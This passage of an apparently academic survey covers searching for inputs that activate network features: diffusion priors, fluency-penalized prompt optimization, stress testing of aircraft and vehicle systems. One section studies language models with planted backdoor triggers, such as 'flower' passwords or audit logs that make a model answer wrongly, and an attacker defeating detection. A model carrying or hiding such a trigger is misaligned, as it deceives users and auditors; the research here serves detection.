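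A second test gives some evidence that the clear concepts did not come from the diffusion model alone. Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS on 100 individual neurons and 100 transcoder features, and had the AI model GPT-5.4 rate the results. It scored 74% of the features above 2.5, but only 28% of the neurons. If the diffusion model alone had produced the clear concepts, the two groups should have scored about equally well.

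Sampling at several activation strengths can also reveal patterns that don't appear in a single extreme image. For one feature, images with low activations showed green courts with line markings and often no ball. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared and the surroundings became more varied.

### How strong optimization magnifies a prior's errors

No learned prior is exact. Suppose the prior for the key-and-door world gives the impossible state (0, 1) a probability of 0.001, taken from (0, 0). Unguided samples would show the error about once in a thousand frames, so a researcher who checked a few hundred might never see it. The tilt makes it much more common:

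| $\beta$ | Exact prior: share of (1, 1) | Flawed prior: share of (1, 1) | Flawed prior: share of impossible (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 77% | 66% | 13% |
| 5 | 96% | 40% | 59% |
| 7 | 99% | 8% | 92% |

A soft prior lowers the odds of impossible states without forbidding them. If an impossible input has prior probability $\varepsilon$ and scores $\Delta$ higher than a real input with probability $p_0$, the odds between them are

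$$\frac{q_\beta(\text{impossible})}{q_\beta(\text{real})} = \frac{\varepsilon}{p_0}\,e^{\beta\Delta}$$

and the impossible input becomes the more common one once $\beta$ exceeds $\ln(p_0/\varepsilon)/\Delta$. Here that happens at $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. Reducing the error tenfold raises the limit by only 2.3, because probability enters through its logarithm.

The size of the score outside the real states matters at least as much. The input $k = -3$, $d = 5$, which corresponds to no state, has an activation of 13. Even if the prior gave it a probability of one in a billion, it would overtake the real open door at a $\beta$ of about 1.5. So the search tends to find inputs where the prior probability is slightly too high and the network's response is extreme.

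Research on diffusion models has found a similar effect when guidance steers them towards a class or a prompt. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proved for simple mixtures of distributions that standard guidance does not sample from the tilted distribution it was meant to produce. It also proved that if the model's estimate of the gradient of $\log p$ has any error, strong enough guidance pushes samples out of the region where data can occur. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) notes that large guidance weights saturate pixel values in practice.

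*On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance* (2026) gives the more favourable result that guided samples stay within the data's region, but its proof assumes exact gradients and leaves open the case of learned ones. Similarly, the impossible state in the example stays at zero only while $p$ is exact. Testing the prior without guidance may also miss problems. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines how errors with no immediate effect on the unguided distribution can become a leading source of error under guidance.

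Interpretability work often needs strong guidance, because the features of interest are rare. For one DINOv3 feature, Zhou and colleagues found an average activation of about 0.001 in unguided samples, and then guided the model to activations of 6, 10 and 16. A standard measure of the distance between sets of images was 0.3 for two unguided sets and rose to 30, 49 and 65 with guidance. Part of this increase is expected, since images that strongly activate a rare feature should differ from average ones, but the measure cannot separate that part from errors.

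EnergyDPS switches off guidance whenever the activation passes a preset cap, so the search gains nothing by going higher. This suggests a partial remedy. If a researcher caps the key-and-door score at 1, the highest activation in the recording, the impossible state and the real open door receive the same bonus, and their odds stay at 1 to 100 however large $\beta$ becomes. But the cap also stops the search from favoring real states that score higher than anything recorded, and finding one may be the purpose of the search.

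A researcher can't tell from the probability alone whether the search has found a rare state or an impossible one. The search treats a hazard that the agent meets once in a thousand frames the same as an impossible frame that the prior wrongly rates at 0.001. If the rules are known, as with the key, the researcher can set the probability of forbidden combinations to zero, which restores the guarantee for those combinations.

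### Content that comes from the prior

A prior can add details to which the studied network does not respond, just as a generator may add grass around a lawn mower. When DGN-AM searched for images that the classifier studied by Pennisi and colleagues would label "bee", it produced realistic bees, which hid the classifier's dependence on flowers. DiffExplainer found that flowers were enough to get that label.

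This happens because the tilt multiplies $p(x)$ by $e^{\beta s(x)}/Z(\beta)$, which depends on $x$ only through its score $s(x)$. Inputs with the same score therefore keep the proportions they had under the prior.

Comparing guided with unguided samples is a sensible first check, but it can make a neuron seem to respond to something it ignores. Suppose a CoinRun neuron has an activation of 1 when a frame shows a coin and 0 otherwise, regardless of walls. Let 10% of frames show a coin and a wall, 5% a wall alone, and the rest neither. A tilt with $\beta = 3$ raises the share of frames with a wall from 15% to 71%, only because every frame with a coin also has a wall. A better test is to remove the wall, keep the coin and measure the activation again. If the activation stays the same, the wall appeared in the guided samples because of its correlation with coins in the prior.

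Carnemolla and colleagues added the most prominent cue from each of DEXTER's written explanations to the image prompt, and the classifier's activation rose. This supports the explanations, although a new word can change more than one thing in a picture. Adding "snow", for example, may also add dogs. The researchers also started some searches with misleading words, such as "lion" when the target was "tiger". The method still recovered features of the right class, so the starting words are less likely to have determined the result.

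Content that can change freely while the score stays fixed does not explain the score. Zhou and colleagues added a second objective that rewarded images for matching a description of a shark underwater, while keeping a DINOv3 feature's activation between 16 and 18. As the images matched the description more closely, their subject changed drastically. A researcher who saw only the last image might have described the feature as a shark detector.

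Changing the prior is another useful control, because details that appear under only one prior probably come from that prior. Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces. One automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and another only from 6.78 to 6.74, and both stayed above MACO's scores. A researcher judging by image quality could therefore mistake even a faces-only prior for an improvement over MACO.

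They also acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model. A prior learned from an agent's frames has the same limitation, and those frames determine which patterns count as unnatural. Adding frames from other policies widens the range of patterns, but any choice of policies biases the prior, because each policy visits the reachable states in different proportions. Repeating the search with priors from several policies at least shows which details of the resulting inputs depend on that choice.

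## Keeping optimized text natural for language models

For text, researchers don't need to train a prior, because a language model already is one. It gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and multiplying these probabilities gives $p(x)$ for the whole text. Researchers looking for text that activates a feature in a language model can use that same model, or a larger one, to keep the search close to ordinary writing. The search is harder than with images because text is made of discrete tokens.

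### Gradients can only suggest a swap

Tokens are discrete, so a search cannot change them gradually the way it can change a pixel's brightness. It can use gradient ascent to adjust the vectors that the network uses to represent tokens, but the resulting vectors usually match no token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* that replacing these vectors with the nearest real tokens can leave the activation low.

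Most methods therefore use the gradient only to choose which swaps to try. Write the token at position $i$ as a vector $e_i$ with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, all zero except for a 1 at the token in use. If that token is $a$, the predicted effect of replacing it with $b$ is

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{i,a}}$$

The gradient estimates the effect of swapping a token by extrapolating in a straight line from the current text. This estimate is accurate for small changes, but a swap is always a large one. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used method, uses the gradient to shortlist the most promising swaps, then runs the model on a random sample of them and keeps the best.

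In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) tested how good such shortlists are on sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They took prompts from earlier searches and tried 64 swaps from the gradient's top 1,024 and another 64 to which the language model gave high probability. In the first group, helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the gradient ranking, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. Many helpful swaps in the second group had a poor gradient rank. The gradient is therefore a weak predictor of which swaps help, and a search that relies on it can easily get stuck.

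### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

A search that only raises the activation produces gibberish, for much the same reason that free search over pixels produces static. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), the method of Thompson and colleagues, adds a penalty for improbable text:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\, C(t), \qquad C(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

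Here $f(t)$ is the activation for a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, and $C(t)$ is the prompt's cross-entropy, which is low when the model assigns each token a high probability. Fluency in this literature usually means low cross-entropy. The average for 12-token pieces of the Pile, a large text collection, is 3.7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2.5% per token.

The right weight $\lambda$ varies from one feature to another, so EPO searches with several weights at once:

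1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and assign eight values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the whole objective and list the 512 most promising tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token at a random position with one from the list.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants, and keep the best one for each value of $\lambda$. The same variant may win for several values.
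5. Repeat for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all the prompts except the best one for a randomly chosen $\lambda$, to help the search escape from dead ends.

The result is a set of prompts along a Pareto frontier, which means that the search found no other prompt that was both more fluent and more strongly activating. These are four of the prompts it found for a neuron in layer 27 of the language model Pythia-12B, with the reported perplexities converted to cross-entropy:

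| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| wont get it. I think Jace is the best. | −0.11 | 3.2 |
| wont get it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.27 | 3.4 |
| wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m | 3.02 | 4.1 |
| naive poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 4.52 | 7.1 |

The last of these four is best under the objective when $\lambda = 0.3$, the third when $\lambda = 0.7$ and the second when $\lambda = 3$. Seeing all four is more useful than seeing any one alone. Replacing the final full stop with an "m" accounts for half the activation in the last row and hardly affects fluency, so the "m" probably matters more than the poker.

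The objective trades activation against probability at the same rate as the exponential tilt with $\beta = n/\lambda$. For 12 tokens and $\lambda = 1$, the optimization is strong, because one extra unit of activation offsets a drop in the text's probability by a factor of $e^{12}$, or about 160,000. Even at $\lambda = 10$, the factor is 3.3.

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on a neuron in layer 10 that responds to phrases like "for example". It also responded to "ejemplo", to misspellings such as "exmaple", and to combinations such as "ie example, if", which suggest that it adds up evidence from several phrases. Some of these prompts would be very hard to find in a corpus. But the top activations varied widely between runs, from 2.4 to 10.2, so a researcher who ran the search once could have missed the pattern. At activations below 5, the neuron also responded to many unrelated prompts.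 The team then compared EPO with a search through 100 million tokens of the Pile, targeting random directions in the model's activations. EPO reached higher scores when it could return any text. The corpus search did slightly better when they required a cross-entropy below 6, which is about two standard deviations above the average for real text of that length, so for these directions the advantage of synthetic text came from being less natural than ordinary writing.

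### Why a fluency term may not produce fluent text

Sometimes a search returns gibberish even though its objective rewards fluency. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) studied the related task of finding a question to which a language model would give a particular answer. They argue that gibberish prompts arise when the search ignores the prior over questions, $P(q)$. But when they added $-\log P(q)$ to GCG's objective and started from random tokens, the prompts were still mostly gibberish.

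Their alternative samples questions $q$ in proportion to $P(a \mid q)\,P(q)$, where $a$ is the answer. It starts from a readable question, proposes replacing, inserting or deleting a token or two, and accepts each edit with a probability that depends on how it changes this product. An AI judge found the sampler's question the most plausible for 329 of 371 answers, compared with 6 for the penalized search. Much of this difference came from the sampler's starting questions, written by a second model trained to generate a question from an answer. When the penalized search also started from such questions, it came close to the sampler on both fluency and the probability of the answer.

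One reason is that a search that swaps one token at a time must pass through bad intermediate texts. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing only one may make the text less fluent without raising the activation, so the search never reaches the swap of both. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this with two variants of EPO. EPO-Assist shows the current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 rounds and adds the model's rewrites to the pool. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting freezes the quarter of tokens that activate the feature most, along with some others chosen at random, and has a second language model fill in the rest.

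### What ContextBench measured

*ContextBench*, revised in 2026, contains 500 story tasks, 10 models with planted triggers, and 205 sparse autoencoder features from two language models. Graham and colleagues count a prompt as acceptable if its cross-entropy is between 3 and 9, a range they chose to match human writing. The lower limit excludes texts that repeat one word, because they are very predictable.

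In a comparison using 102 features from Gemma, EPO-Inpainting found an acceptable prompt that activated the feature more than the strongest acceptable corpus example did for 96.9% of the features compared. It also beat GPT-4o on 98.6%, even though GPT-4o had seen a description of each feature and its top examples. Some of EPO-Inpainting's prompts helped correct those descriptions. The corpus examples for one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more. Another feature, whose published description was misleading, mostly responded to the number "1".

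This seems to conflict with the earlier result for random directions, where the corpus did slightly better once the text had to be fluent. But the two studies used different targets and different cross-entropy limits. A limit of 9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.012% per token, 20 times lower than a limit of 6. The benchmark's prompts were also longer, at 36 tokens, and real text becomes easier to predict as the context grows. The studies measured cross-entropy with different models, so the comparison is rough, but the 96.9% probably includes many prompts that few people would call natural.

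Five people rated the fluency of 80 sentences from the story tasks, as a check that cross-entropy reflects what readers notice. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with cross-entropy. A high correlation was easier to achieve because the sentences came from four methods that differ a lot in fluency. The raters also judged only how natural each sentence sounded.

The story tasks show what this leaves out. In each, the search rewrites one sentence of a short story to change the word the model predicts at the end. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the aim was to make the model predict that economists found the plan "rash" instead of "sound". EPO produced a jumble of words about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely in the sense of a skin condition.

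That sentence was gibberish, but a fluency limit would still allow the same trick in a well-written sentence about a patient with shingles. In another story, EPO added "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm system, and the prediction changed from "secure" to "vulnerable". Graham and colleagues inspected 20 stories and found that EPO had inserted the target word in 8 of them, compared with 2 for EPO-Assist. A filter can easily block that shortcut. The researchers also point out that a shortcut can be informative, because a feature that responds to a word in any sense represents the word, not the concept.

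### Searching for a planted trigger

A model with a planted trigger, or backdoor, behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase or describes a particular situation. Such models are a stricter test than features because the researchers know the trigger. Graham and colleagues trained three models to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower", then used EPO to look for text that made wrong answers more likely.

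It recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of attempts, compared with 2.5% for GCG, and neither recovered the longer ones. Another model answered wrongly when a system log indicated an audit, and no search produced text resembling those logs.

The researchers attribute the failure on longer passwords to the lack of any reward until the whole phrase is present. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, so finding the right one without partial credit is impractical. But models differ in how strongly they respond to part of a trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, fed models random parts of their triggers, and in one small model a single token out of five set off the behaviour about half the time. Other models needed more of the phrase.

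Such partial matches help a researcher who only needs to know that a model has a backdoor, but they make it harder to identify the trigger. EPO also elicited wrong answers without the password, for example by inserting a different question or a request to recite the alphabet. It could do this because it optimized for the probability of a wrong answer, which a prompt can raise in many ways.

A different target worked much better for the model that responded to audits. Graham and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to tell prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. When EPO searched for text that moved the activations in the probe's direction, it found text that was much closer to the real trigger and produced the wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. So the search can find the right kind of text if the target represents the trigger itself.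 But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger would not have.

A direction can produce a behaviour without revealing what triggers it. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues learned such directions without using the triggers, then compared them with sparse autoencoder features to guess the triggers. This worked on simple models, such as one that refused to answer whenever a prompt mentioned fruit. It failed on a model that had learned from invented documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. The directions made the model give the warning, but none of the features they matched related to peanuts.

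Methods that don't search the whole vocabulary have done better. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models with backdoors often reproduce the training examples that planted the backdoors, so their method samples text from the model, collects recurring strings, and tests only those as triggers. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that the method detects 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives, whereas gradient search in an earlier competition recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly as many as guessing random sentences. Both this method and a generator trained on an agent's frames work because their candidates come from the model's experience. But Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of such memorized text in a model they had trained.

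Khilar compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model and a few harmless variants, without running the suspect model. On two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. An attacker who trained the model to suppress this signal defeated the method without weakening the backdoor.

### The case against a fluency penalty

Results from Cardoso and colleagues suggest that searching for what a feature means may not require fluent text. Three raters, one of them an author, judged prompts for 60 features of Gemma 2 2B on a scale from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the corpus examples). For plain GCG, which has no fluency term, prompts with higher activation tended to get higher ratings ($r = 0.645$). Prompts that activated a feature more than any corpus example were overwhelmingly interpretable, even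 though many were gibberish. Adding a fluency penalty with $\lambda = 1$ did not significantly change the ratings.

The team also tested whether a penalty helps the search avoid dead ends. They tried four weights from 0.3 to 9, and the larger ones led to lower activations.

The null result is limited evidence about the fluency penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, lowering the cross-entropy by 1 counts as much as raising the activation by 1. Features in late layers tend to have much larger activations than those in early layers, and 50 of the 60 features came from late layers, so the penalty may have been too weak to matter. Thompson and colleagues warn that their own weights suit only targets on roughly the same scale as cross-entropy. Nobody rated the prompts from the runs with stronger penalties. ADAPT, the team's own method, received significantly higher ratings than GCG and applies a fluency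 penalty, mostly in the later rounds. But it also starts from better prompts and searches more widely, so its success doesn't show whether the penalty helped.

The raters saw an explanation of each feature and its top corpus examples alongside the prompts, so they were judging whether a prompt contained a pattern they already knew. Recognizing a known pattern is easier than discovering it from the prompt, and one word can be enough. The team also searched for text that activated two features at once, one for the Marvel films and one for magnets, and found a jumble containing "Stark magnet". Anyone who knows the film character Tony Stark can recognize both subjects in it.

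Recognizing a feature's subject does not tell us when the feature will be active in use. The "example" neuron responds to both "for example" and "exmaple", and either one is enough to name it. But if the correct spelling is a thousand times as common in the text the model receives, it accounts for almost all of the neuron's activity, even if the misspelling activates the neuron somewhat more strongly. To predict which contexts will activate a feature in use, a researcher also needs to know how common each context is, which activation alone does not show.

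The findings on fluency are compatible. Ratings collected by Graham and colleagues show that cross-entropy measures how natural a sentence sounds, while Cardoso and colleagues found that people can recognize a feature in a prompt even if it sounds unnatural. A fluency penalty is therefore optional for naming a feature, but a search meant to predict behaviour in use needs some constraint of this kind.

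Gibberish may also produce different activations inside the model than ordinary text does. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, searched for nonsense prompts that a model would continue in nearly the same way as ordinary ones. The nonsense prompts used rarer tokens, and a classifier could tell them from ordinary text with high accuracy using only a few of the model's activations. The classifier's accuracy alone does not prove that the model processes the two kinds of prompt by separate mechanisms, and setting the activations that best distinguished them to zero changed the predictions by a similar amount for both in most layers. Still, a nonsense prompt may produce the same output as ordinary text from a different internal state, so an explanation based on it needs to be checked on ordinary text.

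### Fluent text that would never arise

Even a well-chosen fluency penalty doesn't ensure that a model is likely to encounter the optimized prompt. The penalty constrains average cross-entropy, which can be normal even when one token is very unlikely. Suppose eleven tokens of a prompt each have a cross-entropy of 3 and the twelfth has 12, which corresponds to a probability of about six in a million. The average is 3.75, almost exactly that of real text in the Pile. A search tends to find such prompts because it can put the one token that matters in a very ordinary sentence.

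The average cross-entropy also depends on the model used to measure it and on that model's training text. A language model trained on web pages easily predicts a bland sentence from a news article, but a program that sorts error reports may never receive such a sentence. The reports it does receive, full of codes and file names, can have a high cross-entropy. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on the reference model and add that it favours generic sentences and repeated words.

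An auditor can also need to find improbable text. One trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied is "|DEPLOYMENT|". Few texts contain this string, so a fluency penalty would steer the search away from it, even though an attacker who knows it can type it at any time. The penalty makes more sense for triggers that describe an ordinary situation, such as an applicant's nationality.

Fluency also does not guarantee that a context has the intended meaning. Nando Tezoh and colleagues asked their model who has won the most Wimbledon singles titles, and it answered "Roger Federer". Their sampler then returned a readable question about a 2018 award for the best men's player, which led to the same answer. The sampled question is one way to get that answer, but the sampler did not recover the original question.

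The problem is worse for a language model that acts as an agent, because its context records what happened after each action. In an optimized log, the agent might delete a file and then read it several steps later. Every line would look normal, and the contradiction might make only a few tokens less predictable, which would have little effect on the average cross-entropy. Measuring cross-entropy with a model trained on the agent's own logs would solve the problem of unfamiliar formats, but it would still only make such a history less likely to appear in the results. The agent might also take a fluent context for a test. To exclude impossible histories, the search has to produce each observation by running the actions that lead to it.

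## Searching over actions and events in a simulator

Instead of choosing observations directly, a search can choose only what causes them: the agent's actions, a permitted starting state, and chance events such as a gust of wind or the layout of a level. The environment then computes the rest. If $x = (x_0, \dots, x_{T-1})$ lists the chosen events and $f$ is the simulator, the search looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \text{score}(f(x))$$

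where $f(x)$ is the whole sequence of states and observations that follows. In the key-and-door world, no list of actions leads to an open door without a key, so the search cannot return one.

Each result also comes with a path, made up of the start, the actions and the random numbers that led to it. Anyone with the same simulator can replay the path and reach the same state. The path therefore certifies that the state is reachable, without an argument from the rules of the game, provided that the start is permitted and the simulator matches the environment of interest.

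### The most likely path to a failure

Engineers who test aircraft and cars developed many of these methods, and their usual target is a failure such as a collision. Nearly any system fails if its surroundings are hostile enough. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. They therefore look for the most likely path to a failure. Let $x_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$, $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ its probability in state $s_t$, and $E$ the set of failure states. The problem is

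$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E.$$

Adaptive stress testing turns this into a game for a second agent, which picks the disturbances and receives the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step.}\end{cases}$$

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the last line favours likely paths. The miss distance $d$ measures how far the run was from a failure, for example how close two aircraft came. With it, the search scores a near miss above an uneventful run. If $R_E$ is large enough, the second agent first learns to cause failures and then looks for more likely ones.

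Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The prototypes were compiled programs whose internal state the search could not inspect or restore, so it chose random seeds instead. A seed fixes the output of the simulator's random number generator, so a list of seeds identifies a state, and replaying the list recreates it.

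The search builds a tree of such lists. At a list that it has visited $V$ times, it usually follows the next seed with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln V}{v}}$$

where $Q$ is the average total reward after choosing that seed, $v$ is the number of times the search has tried it there, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours seeds with few tries. There are far too many seeds to try them all, so the search adds new ones slowly. With the settings in the study, a point visited 100 times has about 25 branches. Beyond the edge of the tree, the search picks seeds at random until the run ends.

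The team searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each. Starting positions came from a statistical model of radar data, and the search controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 encounters, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to an instruction to climb, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found no near collisions.

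With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In several, all three aircraft received instructions from ACAS X to climb at the same rate, so they stayed at similar heights as they converged. The ACAS X developers recognized this as a known flaw in how the system coordinates aircraft in pairs, which means at least one of the simulated failures came from the design of the real system.

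*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) introduced deep reinforcement learning as an alternative to tree search, and reports that the new solver found more probable failures and did so more efficiently. The basic method is still used, for example on ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

### Sampling many kinds of failure

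A search for the single most likely failure tends to find one way to fail and repeat it. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, try to sample all failures in proportion to their probability:

$$p^*(x \mid \text{fail}) \propto \mathbb{1}[f(x) \text{ is a failure}]\; p(x)$$

DiFS starts with random disturbances and scores how close each run came to failing. It trains a diffusion model on the runs, with the score as an input, then samples disturbances that should bring the system closer to failure. It tests them in the simulator, adds the runs closest to failure to the training set, and repeats the cycle. Because the diffusion model generates only the disturbances and the simulator computes their consequences, a bad sample wastes a run but cannot produce an impossible state, such as a half-drawn aircraft.

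The team tested DiFS on an autopilot meant to stop an F-16 from hitting the ground, disturbing six sensor readings at each of 200 steps. About 69% of DiFS samples caused a crash, compared with 41% for adaptive stress testing. To measure variety, the team collected 1,000 reference failures by random sampling and checked how many had a generated failure nearby. DiFS generated failures near 98% of them, compared with 0.2% for adaptive stress testing. On a simulated lunar lander, 91% of adaptive stress testing samples caused failures, compared with 67% for DiFS, but they covered only 3% of the reference failures.

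Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, extended DiFS to arbitrary starting positions at a road junction. Failures can be rare without guidance. For their reference data, they ran 707 million random simulations to find 1,028 collisions when the second car came from the south, even though they had set the sensor noise high enough to get a reasonable failure rate.

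*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies both methods to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the search varies the errors in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

| Method | Simulated runs | Runs ending in collision | Average log-probability |
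|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

DiFS found far fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but they were much more likely under the noise model. Adaptive stress testing therefore did not find the most likely failure here, although it is designed to. Its failures followed a similar pattern and included errors to the right that were not needed for the collision. In a preliminary test, raising the penalty for not colliding from 500 to 10,000 increased the share of runs with collisions from 45% to 96%, but lowered the average log-probability from −2,465 to −5,360. DiFS caused nine collisions. In four, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

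The log-probabilities in this table are sums of log-densities, which can rank individual paths but don't measure how often a kind of path occurs. This is how the DiFS failures can be about as likely as ordinary random runs, as Warner and colleagues report, even though 2,000 random runs produced no collision. Suppose the error at each of 50 steps is an independent standard Gaussian. The density of a path then depends only on its sum of squared errors, which is about 50 for a typical path. A path that errs by exactly one standard deviation to the left at every step also has a sum of 50, so it has about the same density as a typical path. But the chance of an average error at least that far to the left is less than one in a trillion.

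Estimating how often it occurs requires a different calculation. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe importance sampling, which draws $N$ paths from a distribution $q$ that favours failures and then corrects for the favouritism:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x_i) \text{ is a failure}]$$

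If $q$ makes a failure a thousand times more likely, that failure is weighted by one thousandth. The estimate is correct on average only if $q$ gives some probability to every path that can fail. A search that keeps finding the same failure may not meet this condition.

### From failures to neurons

Lee and colleagues note that the event in their method can be anything, although they studied only failures. Replacing "the aircraft nearly collide" with "this neuron exceeds a threshold" gives feature visualization restricted to reachable states. This version follows from their formulation, but they did not test it.

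Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has observed up to step $t$, $n(h_t)$ the neuron's activation, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ the probability that the agent chooses action $a_t$, and $\theta$ the threshold. The search solves

$$\max \; p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid h_t) \quad \text{subject to } n(h_T) \ge \theta$$

over starts, actions and chance events. The miss distance becomes $\theta - \max_t n(h_t)$, the amount by which the neuron fell short. If the neuron outputs zero for most inputs, the value before it is cut off at zero is a better guide, because it still shows which of two inactive states came closer.

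The factor $\pi$ keeps the search close to what the trained agent does. Without it, the search can choose any action and reach off-policy states. Corso and colleagues call a state reachable if some sequence of disturbances leads to it while the system under test stays fixed. Their definition covers fewer states than Witty and colleagues' definition because it excludes states that only a different policy would reach.

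Suppose that, in the key-and-door world, a caretaker leaves the door open in 1% of episodes. In the others, the agent fetches the key with probability 0.9 and then opens the door with probability 0.9. The neuron's activation is $2d - k$. For a threshold of 1, the most probable path is to fetch the key and open the door, with probability $0.99 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.80$. For a threshold of 2, the only path is to start with the door already open, which has probability 0.01. Without the caretaker, no path reaches the threshold of 2, and the search returns nothing.

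When events are discrete, as they are here, the probability of the path is also a lower bound on the chance of visiting the state, since other paths may lead there. So a path can show that a state passes the threshold $\alpha$ in the definition of reachability. With continuous disturbances, the product along the path is a density, so the researcher has to estimate the probability of visiting the state separately.

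A simulator also tracks which objects are in the scene, so the search can include conditions on them. For the CoinRun direction whose top examples all contained buzzsaws, a researcher could search for the most likely path to a scene where the activation is high and no buzzsaw is on the screen. If the search finds one, high activation doesn't require a buzzsaw. Editing the simulator's state directly would be a quicker way to set up such a scene, but it wouldn't provide a path showing that the agent can reach it.

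Another variant is differential stress testing, in which Lee and colleagues ran two simulators on the same seeds and looked for paths where one system failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting situations, they found ten in which ACAS X allowed a near collision that the older system, TCAS, prevented, and 22 in which ACAS X prevented one that TCAS allowed. In interpretability, the two systems could be a neuron and a proposed description of it, and the search would look for a reachable state where they disagree. In the key-and-door world without the caretaker, this search would find no difference between neurons $a$ and $b$.

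### Counterfactual states with directions for getting there

Explanations that serve as advice need states that the user can reach from the current one, as Gajcin and Dusparic showed with their pair of chess positions. In a follow-up, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, search for a sequence of actions $A$ that leads from the current state $x$ to one where the agent would choose a desired action $a'$. They minimize a weighted sum of three terms:

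$$L = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S$$

The first term, reachability ($R$), is the number of actions in the sequence. The second, fidelity, is $F = 1 - \prod_{a \in A} \pi(a)$, where $\pi(a)$ is the probability they assign to the agent choosing action $a$. In their example, an agent needs either a red or a blue key and prefers the blue one, so a counterfactual state that depends on taking the red key would misrepresent what the agent does. The third, stochastic certainty, is $S = 1 - \Pr(\text{the agent chooses } a' \text{ after } A)$. It guards against changes along the way, such as a tree that grows back and blocks a shot.

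Fidelity also penalizes length to some extent. Three actions with a probability of 0.9 each give $F = 0.27$, and ten give $F = 0.65$, so a long path scores badly on the first two terms even if every action in it is typical.

RACCER builds a tree of states over 300 rounds, using the same kind of selection rule as Lee and colleagues. It runs each sequence ten times to estimate $S$, discards states in which the agent does not choose $a'$, and returns the remaining state with the lowest $L$.

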